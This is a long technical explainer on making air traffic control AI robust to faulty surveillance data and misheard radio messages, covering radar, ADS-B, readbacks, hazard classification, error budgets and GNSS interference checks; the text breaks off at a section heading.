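# Making air traffic control AI tolerate corrupted data feeds and misunderstood radio messages

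## How air traffic control works and what AI does in it

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart, in the air and on the ground, and keeps traffic moving in an orderly way. Controllers work in airport towers, in approach units that handle arrivals and departures, and in en-route centres that handle aircraft at cruising levels. Controllers outside the tower do not see the aircraft they are responsible for. They work from surveillance data (reports of where aircraft and vehicles are), flight data (each flight's identity and intended route) and radio speech. An AI system that assists controllers, or that might one day do part of their work, depends on the same inputs, any of which can be missing, late, wrong or ambiguous.

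### One flight enters a sector

A centre divides its airspace into sectors, each with its own controllers and radio frequency. Suppose an airliner is approaching one of these sectors at flight level 340, roughly 34,000 feet. Its callsign, the name controllers and pilots use for it on the radio, is Norwind 412 (invented).

The sector's controller has information about a flight before it arrives. The airline has filed a flight plan with the callsign, aircraft type, route, speed and requested level, and the centre's computers have added an estimated time at the sector boundary and the level at which the previous sector will hand the flight over. The controller's later entries, such as a new level, also go into this record. The controller's automation system links the record to the surveillance picture. Such a system processes data from radar and other sources, matches aircraft with their flight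 plans and can warn when two aircraft risk coming too close (Patel, 2026, *India's air safety radar picks up gaps in ageing ATC automation systems*). The match usually relies on a code that the aircraft transmits, and a wrong match labels one aircraft with another flight's details.

These systems stay in use for a long time. Patel reported in November 2026 that the automation software at Mumbai, Ahmedabad, Nagpur and Chennai had reached the end of its support period. Patel also reported that Mumbai's replacement was still in testing, though India's airport operator had awarded the contract in October 2022. Anyone who adds AI to a control room should expect to connect it to similarly old software.

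### How the system obtains a position

Primary radar sends out a radio pulse and picks up the echo. Half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance, so an echo that returns after 600 microseconds comes from 90 kilometres away. The direction of the rotating antenna gives the bearing. The aircraft needs no working equipment for this, but the radar shows only a dot that doesn't identify the aircraft or, with most civil radars, give its altitude.

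Secondary radar sends an interrogation signal, and the aircraft's transponder replies with an identity code and the altitude that the aircraft's own instruments measure. The ground station uses the delay of the reply to calculate distance and the direction of the antenna to find bearing. It therefore measures horizontal position itself, but the accuracy of the identity and altitude depends on the equipment on board.

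Multilateration locates an aircraft from the differences in the times at which several ground stations receive its signal. If stations *i* and *j* stand at positions *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ and receive the signal at times *t*ᵢ and *t*ⱼ, the aircraft's position *x* must satisfy

|*x* − *s*ᵢ| − |*x* − *s*ⱼ| = *c*(*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ),

where *c* is the speed of light. Each pair of stations confines the aircraft to a curved surface. Four stations give three independent differences, generally enough to fix a position in three dimensions, and three stations will do if the transponder supplies the altitude. The method needs very good clocks: an error of 100 nanoseconds at one station changes the measured difference in distance by 30 metres.

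With Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B), an aircraft works out its own position, usually using a global navigation satellite system (GNSS) such as GPS. In flight, it broadcasts that position about twice a second, along with its identity, altitude and velocity. The ground station only has to receive these broadcasts.

ADS-B depends directly on GNSS, so an aircraft whose satellite position is wrong will broadcast the wrong position in a well-formed message. A careful system therefore compares ADS-B with an independent source. Primary and secondary radar do not take their positions from GNSS. Multilateration does not use the position the aircraft broadcasts, but many installations synchronise their clocks by GNSS, so an engineer has to find out whether a particular installation does before counting it as an independent check on ADS-B.

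Surveillance also covers the airport surface. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is installing displays at 220 airports whose towers had no surface surveillance. The displays let controllers follow aircraft and vehicles on the ground in real time, including in poor weather. The FAA says the programme has reached nearly half of these airports.

### From reports to tracks

Each report describes an aircraft at one moment, with some error. A long-range radar may take 12 seconds to turn once, and in that time an airliner flying at 480 knots covers 1.6 nautical miles (NM). To fill the gaps between reports, the system keeps a track for each aircraft, a running estimate of its position and velocity built from successive reports.

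Each time a report comes in, the tracking software moves the existing estimate forward to the time of the report, decides which track the report belongs to, and corrects that track part of the way towards it:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (report − prediction).

The gain *K* lies between 0 and 1 in this simple one-dimensional form. If the software predicted 1.6 NM of progress, the radar reported 1.8 NM, and *K* is 0.4, the new estimate is 1.68 NM. A Kalman filter, the standard method, recalculates *K* for every report from the expected errors in the prediction and the sensor. If no report arrives, the software estimates the aircraft's position from its last known velocity for a while, so the symbol on the screen shows a forecast. Displays normally mark such tracks, but an AI that receives the track without the mark cannot distinguish the forecast from a measurement.

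Controllers use tracks to keep aircraft apart by at least the separation minimum, the smallest distance the rules allow between two aircraft. With surveillance, this is typically 5 NM en route and 3 NM around airports, where sensors are closer and usually update faster. Aircraft may pass closer horizontally if they are far enough apart vertically, which means 1,000 feet in most controlled airspace. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each close a 5 NM gap in about 19 seconds.

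### The voice loop

Norwind 412 now has to descend. The controller checks the tracks below it, then radios the flight by callsign and tells it to descend to flight level 240. This is a clearance, an authorisation or instruction to a flight about its level, heading, speed, route or runway. The pilot repeats the level and callsign, which is called the readback. The controller listens and, if the pilot says 220 instead of 240, corrects it at once. A wrong readback that the controller does not correct is a hearback error. After a correct readback, the controller enters the new level in the flight data, if the display does not already have it, and watches the track to check that the aircraft levels off at 240.

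Helmke, Harfmann and Windisch (2021), with colleagues from European research institutes, described checking readbacks as one of a controller's crucial tasks. They wrote that readback errors are rare, but that an undetected one can dramatically affect safety. They judged the speech recognition of the time not reliable enough to catch these errors.

Controllers give instructions, and pilots read them back, make requests and report. A pilot can say that the aircraft is unable to comply, and may depart from a clearance in an emergency, but does not issue clearances. Software that transcribes "flight level two four zero" may therefore have captured a clearance, the readback of one, a request for a different level, or a report that the aircraft has reached that level, and only the clearance changes what the flight is authorised to do. A centre can identify its own controller's voice by taking it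 directly from the headset line. Otherwise, the software has to infer who is speaking. *Research on Speech Recognition Technology in ATMAS*, a paper that China presented in 2025 to a task force of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), describes a language model that infers from the content of a transmission whether a pilot or a controller is talking.

Everyone in a sector shares one radio channel, which carries one speaker at a time. A radio transmits and receives on the same frequency, so whoever is speaking cannot hear anyone else. If two people transmit together, their signals overlap, and listeners within range hear a squeal, a garble or only the stronger voice. Sharing a channel lets pilots overhear clearances to other aircraft and sometimes notice a mistake, but it also limits capacity. If a clearance and its readback take ten seconds, the channel carries at most six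 such exchanges a minute, and every request to repeat a message takes up some of that time. Some centres also send clearances as text over a data link, but controllers still rely on voice for anything urgent. *SPEECH-TO-TEXT TOOLS EASE CONTROLLER WORKLOAD*, from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the partnership that runs Europe's air traffic research programme, gives mishearing and congestion as the reasons for research into speech recognition, which turns audio into words.

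### Four roles for AI

"AI in air traffic control" covers jobs with very different consequences when an input is wrong.

| Role | What the software produces | Who acts on it | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning traffic flow | Forecasts of congestion, suggested routes and departure times | Traffic managers | In service in the United States |
| Transcribing and filling in displays | Text of transmissions; callsigns, levels and headings entered as flight data | Controllers, who correct it | Trials, demonstrations and planned first uses |
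| Warning of errors or conflicts | Alerts about converging aircraft or wrong readbacks | Controllers | Conflict alerts in service, mostly as conventional software; readback alerts in trials |
| Issuing clearances | The clearance itself, by synthetic voice or data link | Pilots | Research and simulation |

### SMART, a planning tool in service

The FAA uses its Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) tool for planning. The FAA's *Duffy Selects Air Space Intelligence to Deploy State-of-the-Art Air Traffic Control Software* (June 2026) announced the contract with Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company that already sold route-planning software to airlines. The agency switched SMART on in a limited mode on 21 September, in the airspace around Washington's three main airports. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, it combines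 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing, and is meant to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 of its en-route centres. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, specialists in Washington analyse SMART's output and forward proposals to the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre sends them to individual facilities, where local managers accept or decline them. Controllers remain responsible for separation, and Phillip Buckendorf, who heads Air Space Intelligence, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that "this is not about automating air traffic control."

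SMART has few published results. By the FAA's own figures, the tool has rerouted 180 flights since its launch, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day over the 50 days to the announcement. In October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked for details of a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards for going nationwide. AVweb noted that the November statement did not address their questions about testing and training. But Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that officials say phased testing, staff training and assessments came before the expansion. In WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, the controllers' union says it had no part in designing, testing or implementing the tool.

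Three days after the expansion, the FAA stopped departures across the country because of a telecommunications failure. The FAA denied that SMART was the cause, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said a project to replace copper wiring had overloaded the network, according to Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop*. House Democrats had already asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to examine the software, partly out of concern that it might "hallucinate safety-critical information". That worry fits a chatbot better than SMART, which Davis says uses predictive machine learning, not generative AI. But a forecast based on a stale weather feed or a wrong staffing figure can still be badly off. The result would probably be a pointless detour or, worse, more flights in a sector than its controllers can comfortably handle.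 Several people can reject SMART's proposal before it takes effect, and controllers still separate whatever traffic arrives.

### Speech tools: close to service, with little sign of routine use

Controllers often have to enter into the system by hand what they have just said on the radio. If software transcribes their speech and fills in the display, they only have to correct it. The speech recognition developed in HAAWAII, a European research project, can reduce workload as well as flag mistakes, according to CORDIS's *Better automatic speech recognition for safer air traffic control*, a summary published by the European Commission.

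The European work on speech recognition that is furthest along seems to be for ground traffic at Frankfurt. *A mutual understanding*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), explains that from 2024 apron controllers, who direct aircraft around the parking areas, would have to enter every spoken taxi clearance by mouse or keyboard. With a speech recognition rate of 90 per cent, they would have to enter only one in ten by hand. DLR has since licensed its technology to a Heidelberg company, EML Speech Technology, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking named the Frankfurt apron as the first planned application. Errors in taxi routes, however, have different consequences from errors in flight levels.

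For airborne traffic, the evidence is further from operational use. A SESAR project on recognising spoken commands and entering them directly in the controller's display produced the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *D4.1.120-PJ.10-W2-96 ASR TRL6 CONTEXTUAL NOTE*. "TRL6" is level 6 on the nine-step scale of technology readiness, which means a prototype has been shown to work in a realistic environment. Helmke, Ohneiser and colleagues (2025), in *DLR--Skyguide Cooperation Speech Understanding Results for Skyguide Voice Recordings*, ran models adapted to Vienna's airspace on recordings from the Swiss provider Skyguide. This is a fair test of whether a model works in another airspace, but it doesn't show how a busy controller would handle a wrong entry. In Singapore, speech recognition is a subject of a joint research agreement with the Austrian supplier Frequentis, as Asian Aviation's *ICAI, Frequentis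 partner on APAC airspace* reported. None of this confirms routine use at a European or Asian control centre, although a provider could have begun without much publicity.

In the United States, Midwest Air Traffic Control Service, which runs contract towers, plans to let staff search radio transcripts for incident investigations and training. AVweb's *Contract Towers to Adopt AI Technology* gives no rollout date. A transcription error in this use would mislead an investigator, who can replay the audio to check the transcript.

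### Warnings, and clearances from a machine

Conflict alerts are an old technology and do not need machine learning. The software projects two aircraft tracks a short way ahead and warns the controller if the predicted distance between them falls below a set limit. Speech recognition would add what pilots and controllers say to the data on aircraft movements. ICAO's *A Safety Protection System Based on Speech Recognition*, a follow-up paper from China, describes combining voice data with surveillance tracks to compare instructions with actual flight in real time. The earlier Chinese design put the speech software on a separate server, physically isolated from the core control functions, so that its failure would not disable them. The German manufacturer Rohde & Schwarz showed a product at a Lisbon trade fair in 2026 that transcribes radio traffic, updates flight data and flags readbacks that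 do not match the instruction. *Tekoäly alkaa tulkita lentäjän ja lennonjohdon välistä radioliikennettä*, an article about the product in the Finnish trade publication ETN, includes no error rates.

No air navigation provider is publicly known to let an AI issue clearances to airliners in live traffic. Semafor's *London, Singapore test AI in air traffic control* (2025) reported that both places were testing AI control systems, but a test can run in a simulator or alongside the live operation without sending pilots any instructions. To issue clearances, the software would have to choose each one using the tracks and flight data, transmit it, interpret the readback, and detect whether the aircraft did something else. In AI's other roles, a traffic manager or controller can reject a bad output before it reaches the cockpit. A pilot who received a clearance directly from the software would be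 the first person to see or hear it, and would not have the controller's traffic picture to check it against.

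## Stating what can go wrong and how much error is tolerable

Before choosing safeguards for an air traffic control AI, its builders need to know how each input can fail and how much harm each failure could do. Aviation engineers work this out in a functional hazard assessment. They start before the design exists, so they describe each hazard by the function that fails, such as showing the controller where aircraft are, and identify the faulty component later. EUROCONTROL's *SAM Toolkit* presents the method that this European air traffic organisation developed in the 2000s. The method has three stages, starting with the functional hazard assessment. In the second, engineers check whether a proposed design can meet the safety targets, and in the third, they check whether the finished system does.

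### Four questions for each input

A team finds hazards by checking each function against a list of ways it could fail. EUROCONTROL's guidance on *Identification of Failure Modes, External Events and Hazards* gives more than twenty, including total loss, delay, out-of-sequence data, and misheard or misunderstood speech. For an AI that depends on incoming data, four cases cover most of them: the input is lost, it is late, it is wrong and flagged as wrong, or it is wrong and not flagged. In the last case, called undetected corruption, the input passes every check and the software uses it as if it were right.

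EUROCONTROL recommends that each hazard description include the failure, the function, the duration and the setting. A description for Norwind 412 might be "undetected corruption of the cleared level supplied to the conflict alert, for more than 30 seconds, in an en-route sector".

The team also has to decide where the system ends. In EUROCONTROL's example, an incorrectly filed flight plan causes a display to show the wrong status for an aircraft's approval to fly with reduced vertical separation, and a controller then applies the wrong separation minimum. The hazard is the wrong status if the team is assessing only the display software, but the wrong separation minimum if it is assessing the whole service. Similarly, a team that assesses only a speech recogniser will identify wrong words as the hazards, which look harmless at that level.

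The table below applies the four questions to the three inputs. In the last role, the software is the controller, so it has to interpret pilots' speech.

| Input and failure | Planning traffic flow | Transcribing and filling in displays | Warning of errors or conflicts | Issuing clearances | Who could still notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance data: lost | Forecast relies on filed plans | Harder to tell which callsign was spoken | No alerts for the affected aircraft | No basis for separating traffic | Controller, if the display marks the loss |
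| Surveillance data: late | Slight error | New arrivals missing from the list of likely callsigns | Late alert | Clearance based on an old position | Software that checks time stamps |
| Surveillance data: wrong, flagged | Report ignored | Little effect | Alert marked as doubtful | Wider spacing, or referral to a person | Controller and technicians |
| Surveillance data: wrong, not flagged | Slight error, unless many aircraft are affected | Wrong callsign preferred | Missed or false alert | One aircraft sent towards another | Anyone with an independent sensor; pilots, by sight or collision warning |
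| Flight data: lost | Flight missing from the forecast | No record to fill in | Alert based on the track alone | No route or destination to work from | Controller, who sees an unlabelled track |
| Flight data: late | Flight counted in the wrong period | Old level on display | Alert uses the old level | Clearance based on an outdated route | Previous sector's controller; pilot |
| Flight data: wrong, flagged | Flight estimated or left out | Field left for the controller | Alert based on the track alone | Query to the pilot or a person on the ground | Controller |
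| Flight data: wrong, not flagged | Sector demand miscounted | Command entered for the wrong flight | Alert uses the wrong level | Clearance to the wrong aircraft, or for the wrong route | Pilot, who knows the intended route |
| Radio speech: lost | None | Controller types the entry | No readback check | Clearance unconfirmed | Controller or pilot, from the silence |
| Radio speech: late | None | Controller may already have typed the entry | Alert after the aircraft has started to move | Needless repeat, or two people talking at once | Controller; pilot |
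| Radio speech: wrong, flagged | None | Doubtful entry highlighted | Prompt to check the readback | Request to say again | Controller; pilot |
| Radio speech: wrong, not flagged | None | Wrong text or level | Wrong readback passed, or correct one challenged | Wrong readback accepted | Controller listening to the channel, if there is one; later, anyone watching the track |

### Why an unflagged error is usually worse than a loss

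EUROCONTROL's *Severity Classification Scheme* sorts hazards into five classes by their effect on operations and lists indicators for choosing the class, including how easily staff can detect and diagnose the fault. *Ensuring Safety for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Automatic Speech Recognition in Air Traffic Control Environment* (Pinska-Chauvin, Helmke and colleagues, 2023) gives the maximum frequency for each class.

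| Class | Effect | Maximum frequency per flight hour | Detection indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accident | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Misleading and undetected |
| 2 | Serious incident | 1 in 1,000,000 | Ambiguous, with a wrong diagnosis likely |
| 3 | Major incident | 1 in 100,000 | Detectable, but may need interpretation |
| 4 | Significant incident | 1 in 1,000 | Clearly announced and easy to detect |
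| 5 | No immediate effect on safety | No target | Clearly announced, with a very reliable diagnosis |

Controllers can switch to another way of working only if they know that a feed has failed. The FAA's *Preliminary Hazard Analysis For Capstone ADS-B Radar-Like Services*, from an early ADS-B programme in Alaska, includes a case in which one of two aircraft on approach stops providing ADS-B data. The two could lose separation, so as a precaution the controller separates them by another means. If the aircraft had broadcast a wrong position instead, the controller would have seen an ordinary track and had no reason to change anything.

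Engineers call this kind of protection integrity. ICAO's *Guidance Material on Building Safety Case for ADS B separation* defines it as a system's ability to warn users in time when they should not rely on it. A feed can therefore be accurate almost all the time and still have poor integrity.

An unnoticed loss of data can mislead a controller in the same way as a wrong position. If one aircraft drops off a crowded display without a warning, its airspace looks empty. Losing every track in several sectors can also be worse than having one wrong track. EUROCONTROL's exposure indicator puts a hazard to a single aircraft in class 4 and a hazard to all aircraft in several sectors in class 2, which is more severe. When the indicators point to different classes, EUROCONTROL suggests starting from the most severe and recording the others. It describes the scheme as an aid to subjective judgement.

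### One misheard level

Suppose someone on the frequency says "two two zero" and the recogniser outputs "two four zero". If the transcript is for an incident investigation, someone has to spend a few minutes checking the recording.

The same mistake on a controller's display puts 240 beside an aircraft that the controller has just cleared to 220. The pilot follows the spoken clearance, so the aircraft still goes to 220. But if the conflict alert uses the displayed level, it will calculate that the aircraft stops at 240 and may not warn about another flight at 230.

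Now suppose the software issues clearances. It clears Norwind 412 to 240, above a flight at 230, and the pilot reads back 220. The software recognises this as 240 and accepts it, which is a hearback error with no controller listening. Norwind 412 loses its 1,000 feet of vertical separation as soon as it descends below 240, and at 2,000 feet a minute it reaches 230 half a minute later. A radar that turns once every 12 seconds will report it two or three times in that time. The recogniser has made the same mistake in all three cases, but here the aircraft flies the wrong level and the error can be detected only from its track.

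### The Frankfurt apron

*Safety Aspects of Supporting Apron Controllers with Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Kleinert, Ohneiser and colleagues, 2023) assesses DLR's speech software for use on Frankfurt's apron. The software extracts commands from the controller's speech and enters them in the airport's surface guidance system, which displays taxi routes, stops and give-way instructions.

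The team sorted possible software errors into functionality, timing, sequencing, and data and error handling. They checked these against 26 common causes and added faults specific to the task, such as misdetecting the callsign of a flight the controller is responsible for. They scored each error on ten-step scales for severity, probability and the chance of detecting it in time, then combined the scores into a risk priority number. This number is conventionally the product of the three scores, which can make very different risks look alike. A rare, catastrophic error that nobody would notice scores 100 (10 × 1 × 10), as does a frequent nuisance (2 × 10 × 5).

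The team planned to have controllers approve any command with a high enough hazard score before the software carried it out. To the team's surprise, no score was high enough to require approval, so the software carried out every command that passed its plausibility checks. Kleinert and colleagues published this result without a table of the hazards and their scores, so outsiders cannot check the individual ratings.

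The team named the handover of a flight to another controller as the most critical command. If the software hands over a flight by mistake, it rejects all further commands from the controller who is actually in charge of that flight, so the team added a button to undo a handover with one click. For every command, the software also highlights the aircraft whose callsign it has recognised, discards impossible combinations such as two parking positions in one transmission, and displays a message when the command does not fit the traffic.

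The result depends heavily on the setting. Apron controllers are not responsible for runways, where speeds are higher and mistakes do more damage, and the guidance system had no automatic alerts that a wrong entry could trigger or suppress. Kleinert and colleagues expect a different outcome if either condition changes. Frankfurt itself could add such alerts, since one of their reasons for introducing speech recognition is that future European rules will require more alerts.

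The assessment also depends on controllers correcting the errors that the checks miss. In early simulations, controllers left some errors uncorrected because the simulated pilots followed the spoken instruction regardless of what the display showed. This is reasonable when nothing else uses the display entry, but it would be a bad habit in a system with alerts.

### Approach and en-route traffic

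Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues carried out a later assessment for aircraft in the air, in the SESAR project on entering spoken commands in the controller's display. They identified eight hazards:

- a significant delay in recognising or displaying a callsign or command
- a missed callsign when a pilot speaks
- a missed callsign when a controller speaks
- a wrong callsign when a pilot speaks
- a wrong callsign when a controller speaks
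- a missed command
- a wrong command
- a command displayed for the wrong flight.

A workshop of three controllers, concept designers and safety experts put all eight in class 5, no immediate effect on safety. The rating for a wrong callsign when a pilot speaks is the hardest to accept. The software highlights the wrong aircraft, the controller may then give that aircraft a clearance meant for the caller, and an unintended change of trajectory could follow, according to the assessment. The workshop reasoned that controllers already confuse similar callsigns today, and that the readback, a colleague or existing monitoring tools would usually catch the mistake. Class 5 here therefore means not much worse than now, provided the other safeguards work. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues accept that the risks may need a more detailed assessment if conflict detection or other safety tools start to use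 the speech output.

Because class 5 has no safety target, the project based its requirements on what controllers need for their work. The software must recognise more than 85% of controllers' commands and get fewer than 2.5% wrong. It must deliver 99.9% of its results, apart from callsigns, within two seconds of the end of a transmission. It must not highlight a callsign when its confidence is low, and controllers must be able to correct the software's entries and switch it off.

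In a simulation of arrivals at Vienna with 12 controllers, the software recognised 92.5% of the commands that belong in the aircraft labels and got 2.4% wrong, just inside the limit. Controllers corrected about half of the missing and wrong entries, and 219 of 6,400 commands (3.4%) remained incorrect. Some errors may have remained because the display accepted an entry after ten seconds unless the controller rejected or corrected it.

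When controllers entered everything themselves with a mouse, 617 of 6,320 commands were wrong or missing. That is 9.8%, although the article gives 11.6%. Speech recognition left about a third as many faulty labels as manual entry. This is a good argument for using speech recognition as an aid, but it doesn't show that software could safely act on the labels.

### An error budget

A limit of 2.5% per command has to be converted to an hourly rate before it can be compared with a target per flight hour. If a flight receives ten spoken commands an hour, a 2.5% error rate produces 0.25 wrong entries per flight hour. If every wrong entry caused a major incident, the rate would be 25,000 times the class 3 limit. The project can tolerate 2.5% because aircraft follow the controller's voice and the software's entry is only a copy. If software acts on its own entries, its designers would have to account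 for that factor of 25,000 with extra checks or with evidence that most of the errors do no harm.

Suppose they add two checks that each miss 10% of errors. If the checks are independent, both miss 1% of errors (0.1 × 0.1), and the factor falls from 25,000 to 250.

The checks may not be independent, however. A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats two safeguards that the designers counted as separate. If a fifth of each check's misses share a cause, both checks miss

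0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)² = 0.02 + 0.0064 = 2.64%.

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidence. The formula is slightly simplified, and an exact calculation gives 2.65%. The remaining factor is now 660. Adding more checks of the same kind hardly helps. A third check with the same shared weakness lowers the joint miss rate only to 2.05%, whereas three fully independent checks would lower it to 0.1%.

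These figures are illustrative, and 10% may be optimistic for a human check. In the Vienna simulation, controllers left nearly half of the faulty labels uncorrected, though they may have noticed some of them and chosen not to fix them. A controller who checks software is also not fully independent of it. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues point out that highlighting the wrong aircraft can reinforce the controller's belief that it is the right one.

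Before designers can claim that two checks are independent, they have to trace what the checks share, including sensors, clocks, networks, software, training data and people. For example, a speech recogniser that uses surveillance data to narrow down the callsigns is not a fully independent check on that data.

Checks that share no components can still fail together when conditions are bad. Suppose two checks each miss 5% of errors on a clear channel and 30% on a noisy one, and a fifth of errors occur on the noisy channel. Each check misses 10% of errors overall, so if their misses were independent, both would miss the same error 1% of the time. The actual rate is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.3² = 2%, twice as high, even though neither check affects the other.

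The designers therefore also need to run both checks on the same known errors and count how often both miss. A test with 100 errors is too small, because the expected number of joint misses is one if the checks fail independently and two or three in the common-cause example. With 2,000 errors, the expected numbers are 20 and 53. Wrong readbacks and false positions are too rare in normal traffic to supply that many quickly, so most of the errors would have to be artificial. The test would also have to cover noisy channels and degraded surveillance as well as good conditions.

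## Checking surveillance data before the AI relies on it

Conflict alerts, a speech recogniser's list of likely callsigns and any clearance that software might choose all depend on the same tracks, so one wrong position can cause errors in several functions. Checks on surveillance data should keep bad reports out of the tracks and label each track with its age, the sensors that produced it and any doubt about its position before the AI uses it.

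### How faults look in the data

A single odd report rarely shows what caused it. A position may be missing because of interference, a broken transponder or a mountain between the aircraft and the receiver. The checks therefore look for patterns in the data, and engineers trace the cause afterwards.

| Fault | How it looks | Check most likely to expose it | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
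| Gap | No reports, or reports without a position | Time since the last position | One lost aircraft on a crowded display |
| Frozen or late report | An old position that arrives as if it were new | Time stamp; movement compared with reported speed | A delay of a second or two |
| Jump | The aircraft moves further than it could have flown | Physical limits; predicted track | A small jump |
| Slow drift | Each report fits the last, but the error grows | Independent sensor | Almost any drift, if there is no second sensor |
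| False aircraft | A normal-looking track with no aircraft there | Primary radar; multilateration | A false track in an area with ADS-B only |
| Swapped identity | A correct position with another flight's callsign, or one address in two places | Continuity of the aircraft's address; flight plan | A swap between two flights close together |
| No position sent | Nothing | Primary radar; on the ground, surface radar or cameras | Anything outside their coverage |

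During a gap, the aircraft's other messages can help narrow down the cause. *Protecting GNSS for Safe Aviation* (Liu, Lo and Walter) explains that under the ADS-B standards, an aircraft that loses GNSS but still has its pressure altitude should keep transmitting, using a message type that means "no position". If no new position arrives within two seconds, the transmitter must clear the old one. Messages without positions therefore suggest a problem with GNSS or the equipment on board, while complete silence suggests a problem with the transponder or receiver, or terrain blocking the signal. If a position stays unchanged for ten seconds in flight, either the aircraft is not following the standard or something on the ground is repeating old data.

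PNT Labs' *GNSS Spoofing Detection in Aviation using ADS-B Data* (2026) describes aircraft that broadcast two inconsistent positions within a short time during interference. Each aircraft has a unique 24-bit address, but a surveillance system may treat the two positions as two aircraft sharing an address. If the software deletes both as false, it removes a real aircraft from the traffic picture.

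If an aircraft or vehicle sends no position, the software has no report to check. It needs a map of what each sensor can detect, and where, so that it can tell an empty area from an unobserved one.

### How common GNSS interference is

Jamming leaves a GNSS receiver without a usable signal, so the position goes missing or becomes less certain. Spoofing makes the receiver calculate a false position, often without any sign of trouble.

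*Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), by the airline association IATA, uses recordings from aircraft to count losses of GPS signal. It reports 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and, provisionally, 57.1 in 2025. A single flight can have several losses. IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing, so the count probably leaves out false positions that the aircraft accepted.

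Other figures measure different things:

- Six European states reported to ICAO that interference disrupted nearly 123,000 flights between January and April 2025. In April it affected more than 27% of flights in the region, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*.
- EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which relays the figure from Aviation Week, also quotes an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher.
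- About 40% of Europe's civil flights operate in affected zones, the EU's defence commissioner said in BTA's *Around 40% of Civil Flights in Europe Operate in Areas with Jammed Satellite Navigation*. This is a measure of exposure, and many of those flights may have had no trouble.

EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference will persist for the foreseeable future. An AI that uses ADS-B should therefore treat interference as a normal operating condition, at least in and around the affected regions.

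The effects can also persist after an aircraft leaves the affected area. IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover, long enough for an airliner at 480 knots to fly 240 NM. A workshop presentation published by ICAO (2026) covered 397 transatlantic flights that had encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. About 74% reported good position quality again once they left the area, but about 10% still reported none when they reached oceanic airspace. The software therefore has to keep track of which aircraft have recently flown through an affected region, as well as which regions are affected.

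### Format and time stamps

The software should first run the checks that need the least computation. *Automatic dependent surveillance-broadcast (ADS-B) anomalous messages and attack type detection* (Ahmed et al., 2025) explains that some of the 112 bits in an ADS-B message let the receiver detect transmission errors. This parity check catches messages damaged in transmission, but it doesn't catch a false position that is correctly encoded. The software should also reject impossible values, such as a latitude above 90 degrees, along with duplicates and reports whose time stamps are in the future or too old.

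Time stamps need particular care because the receiver usually adds them. At 480 knots, a one-second error shifts an aircraft's apparent position 247 metres along its path.

In *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*, Park, Lee and Son (2026) show that poor clocks can badly distort a search for false positions. They analysed 607 million reports that volunteers' receivers collected over Northeast Asia between December 2025 and February 2026. Their software first picked out reports that implied a speed above 650 metres per second. It then fitted a smooth curve through neighbouring reports from the same aircraft, leaving out the suspect one. A report counted as a real anomaly only if it lay unusually far from both the curve and the previous report.

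From 29 December to the end of January, when a notice warned pilots of unreliable GPS in South Korean airspace, the first step produced 54,309 suspects. The software dismissed 50,510 of them (93%) because they lay close enough to the surrounding track, and only 3,065 passed both tests. Park and colleagues attribute such false suspects to receiver timing. An air traffic control provider should have better clocks than a volunteer network, but it still has to monitor them, or most of the faults it detects may come from its own receivers.

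### The quality values that ADS-B reports about itself

Aircraft also broadcast estimates of how far their reported position may be from their true position. The Navigation Accuracy Category for Position (NACp) stands for a radius that should contain the true position 95% of the time. According to Liu and colleagues, the Navigation Integrity Category (NIC) stands for a radius that should contain it 99.999% of the time. PNT Labs gives 95% for NIC as well, so a designer should take the definition from the standard.

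Higher values are better. US rules require a NACp of at least 8 and a NIC of at least 7, which means a radius below 0.2 NM (370 metres). A NIC of 6 allows a radius of up to 0.6 NM, and a NIC of 0 means the radius is unknown or above 20 NM. One further value describes the chance of an undetected error in the position source, and another describes the care taken in designing the avionics.

A low NIC is a useful sign of jamming. *Wide-Area GNSS Interference Monitoring with CYGNSS GNSS-R Delay-Doppler Noise Floor Observations* (2026) classifies a report as degraded at NIC 6 or below. It counts a period as real interference only when degraded reports coincide with announced tests at White Sands in the United States. Requiring a second source is sensible because Liu and colleagues saw healthy flights switch between NIC 6 and 7 and faulty installations send 0 for an entire flight. A sudden drop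 on several aircraft in one area is much stronger evidence of jamming than one low value.

A high NIC is poor evidence that a position is true. The receiver calculates it from the signals it accepts, so the value can stay high during spoofing. Of the 3,065 anomalies that Park and colleagues confirmed while the GPS warning was in force, 99.54% had a NIC of at least 7 and 99.68% had a NACp of at least 8. A filter that rejected reports below NIC 7 would have stopped about 14 of them. These percentages apply only to position jumps, because jamming that removes the position or lowers its quality would not appear in the sample.

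Software can therefore use a low value to reject a report or give it less weight, but it should not use a high value to overrule another check. EASA and EUROCONTROL describe work on a new ADS-B message in which receivers would report interference directly. The message should help when the receiver detects the interference, but a spoofed receiver could still report that there is none.

### Physical limits

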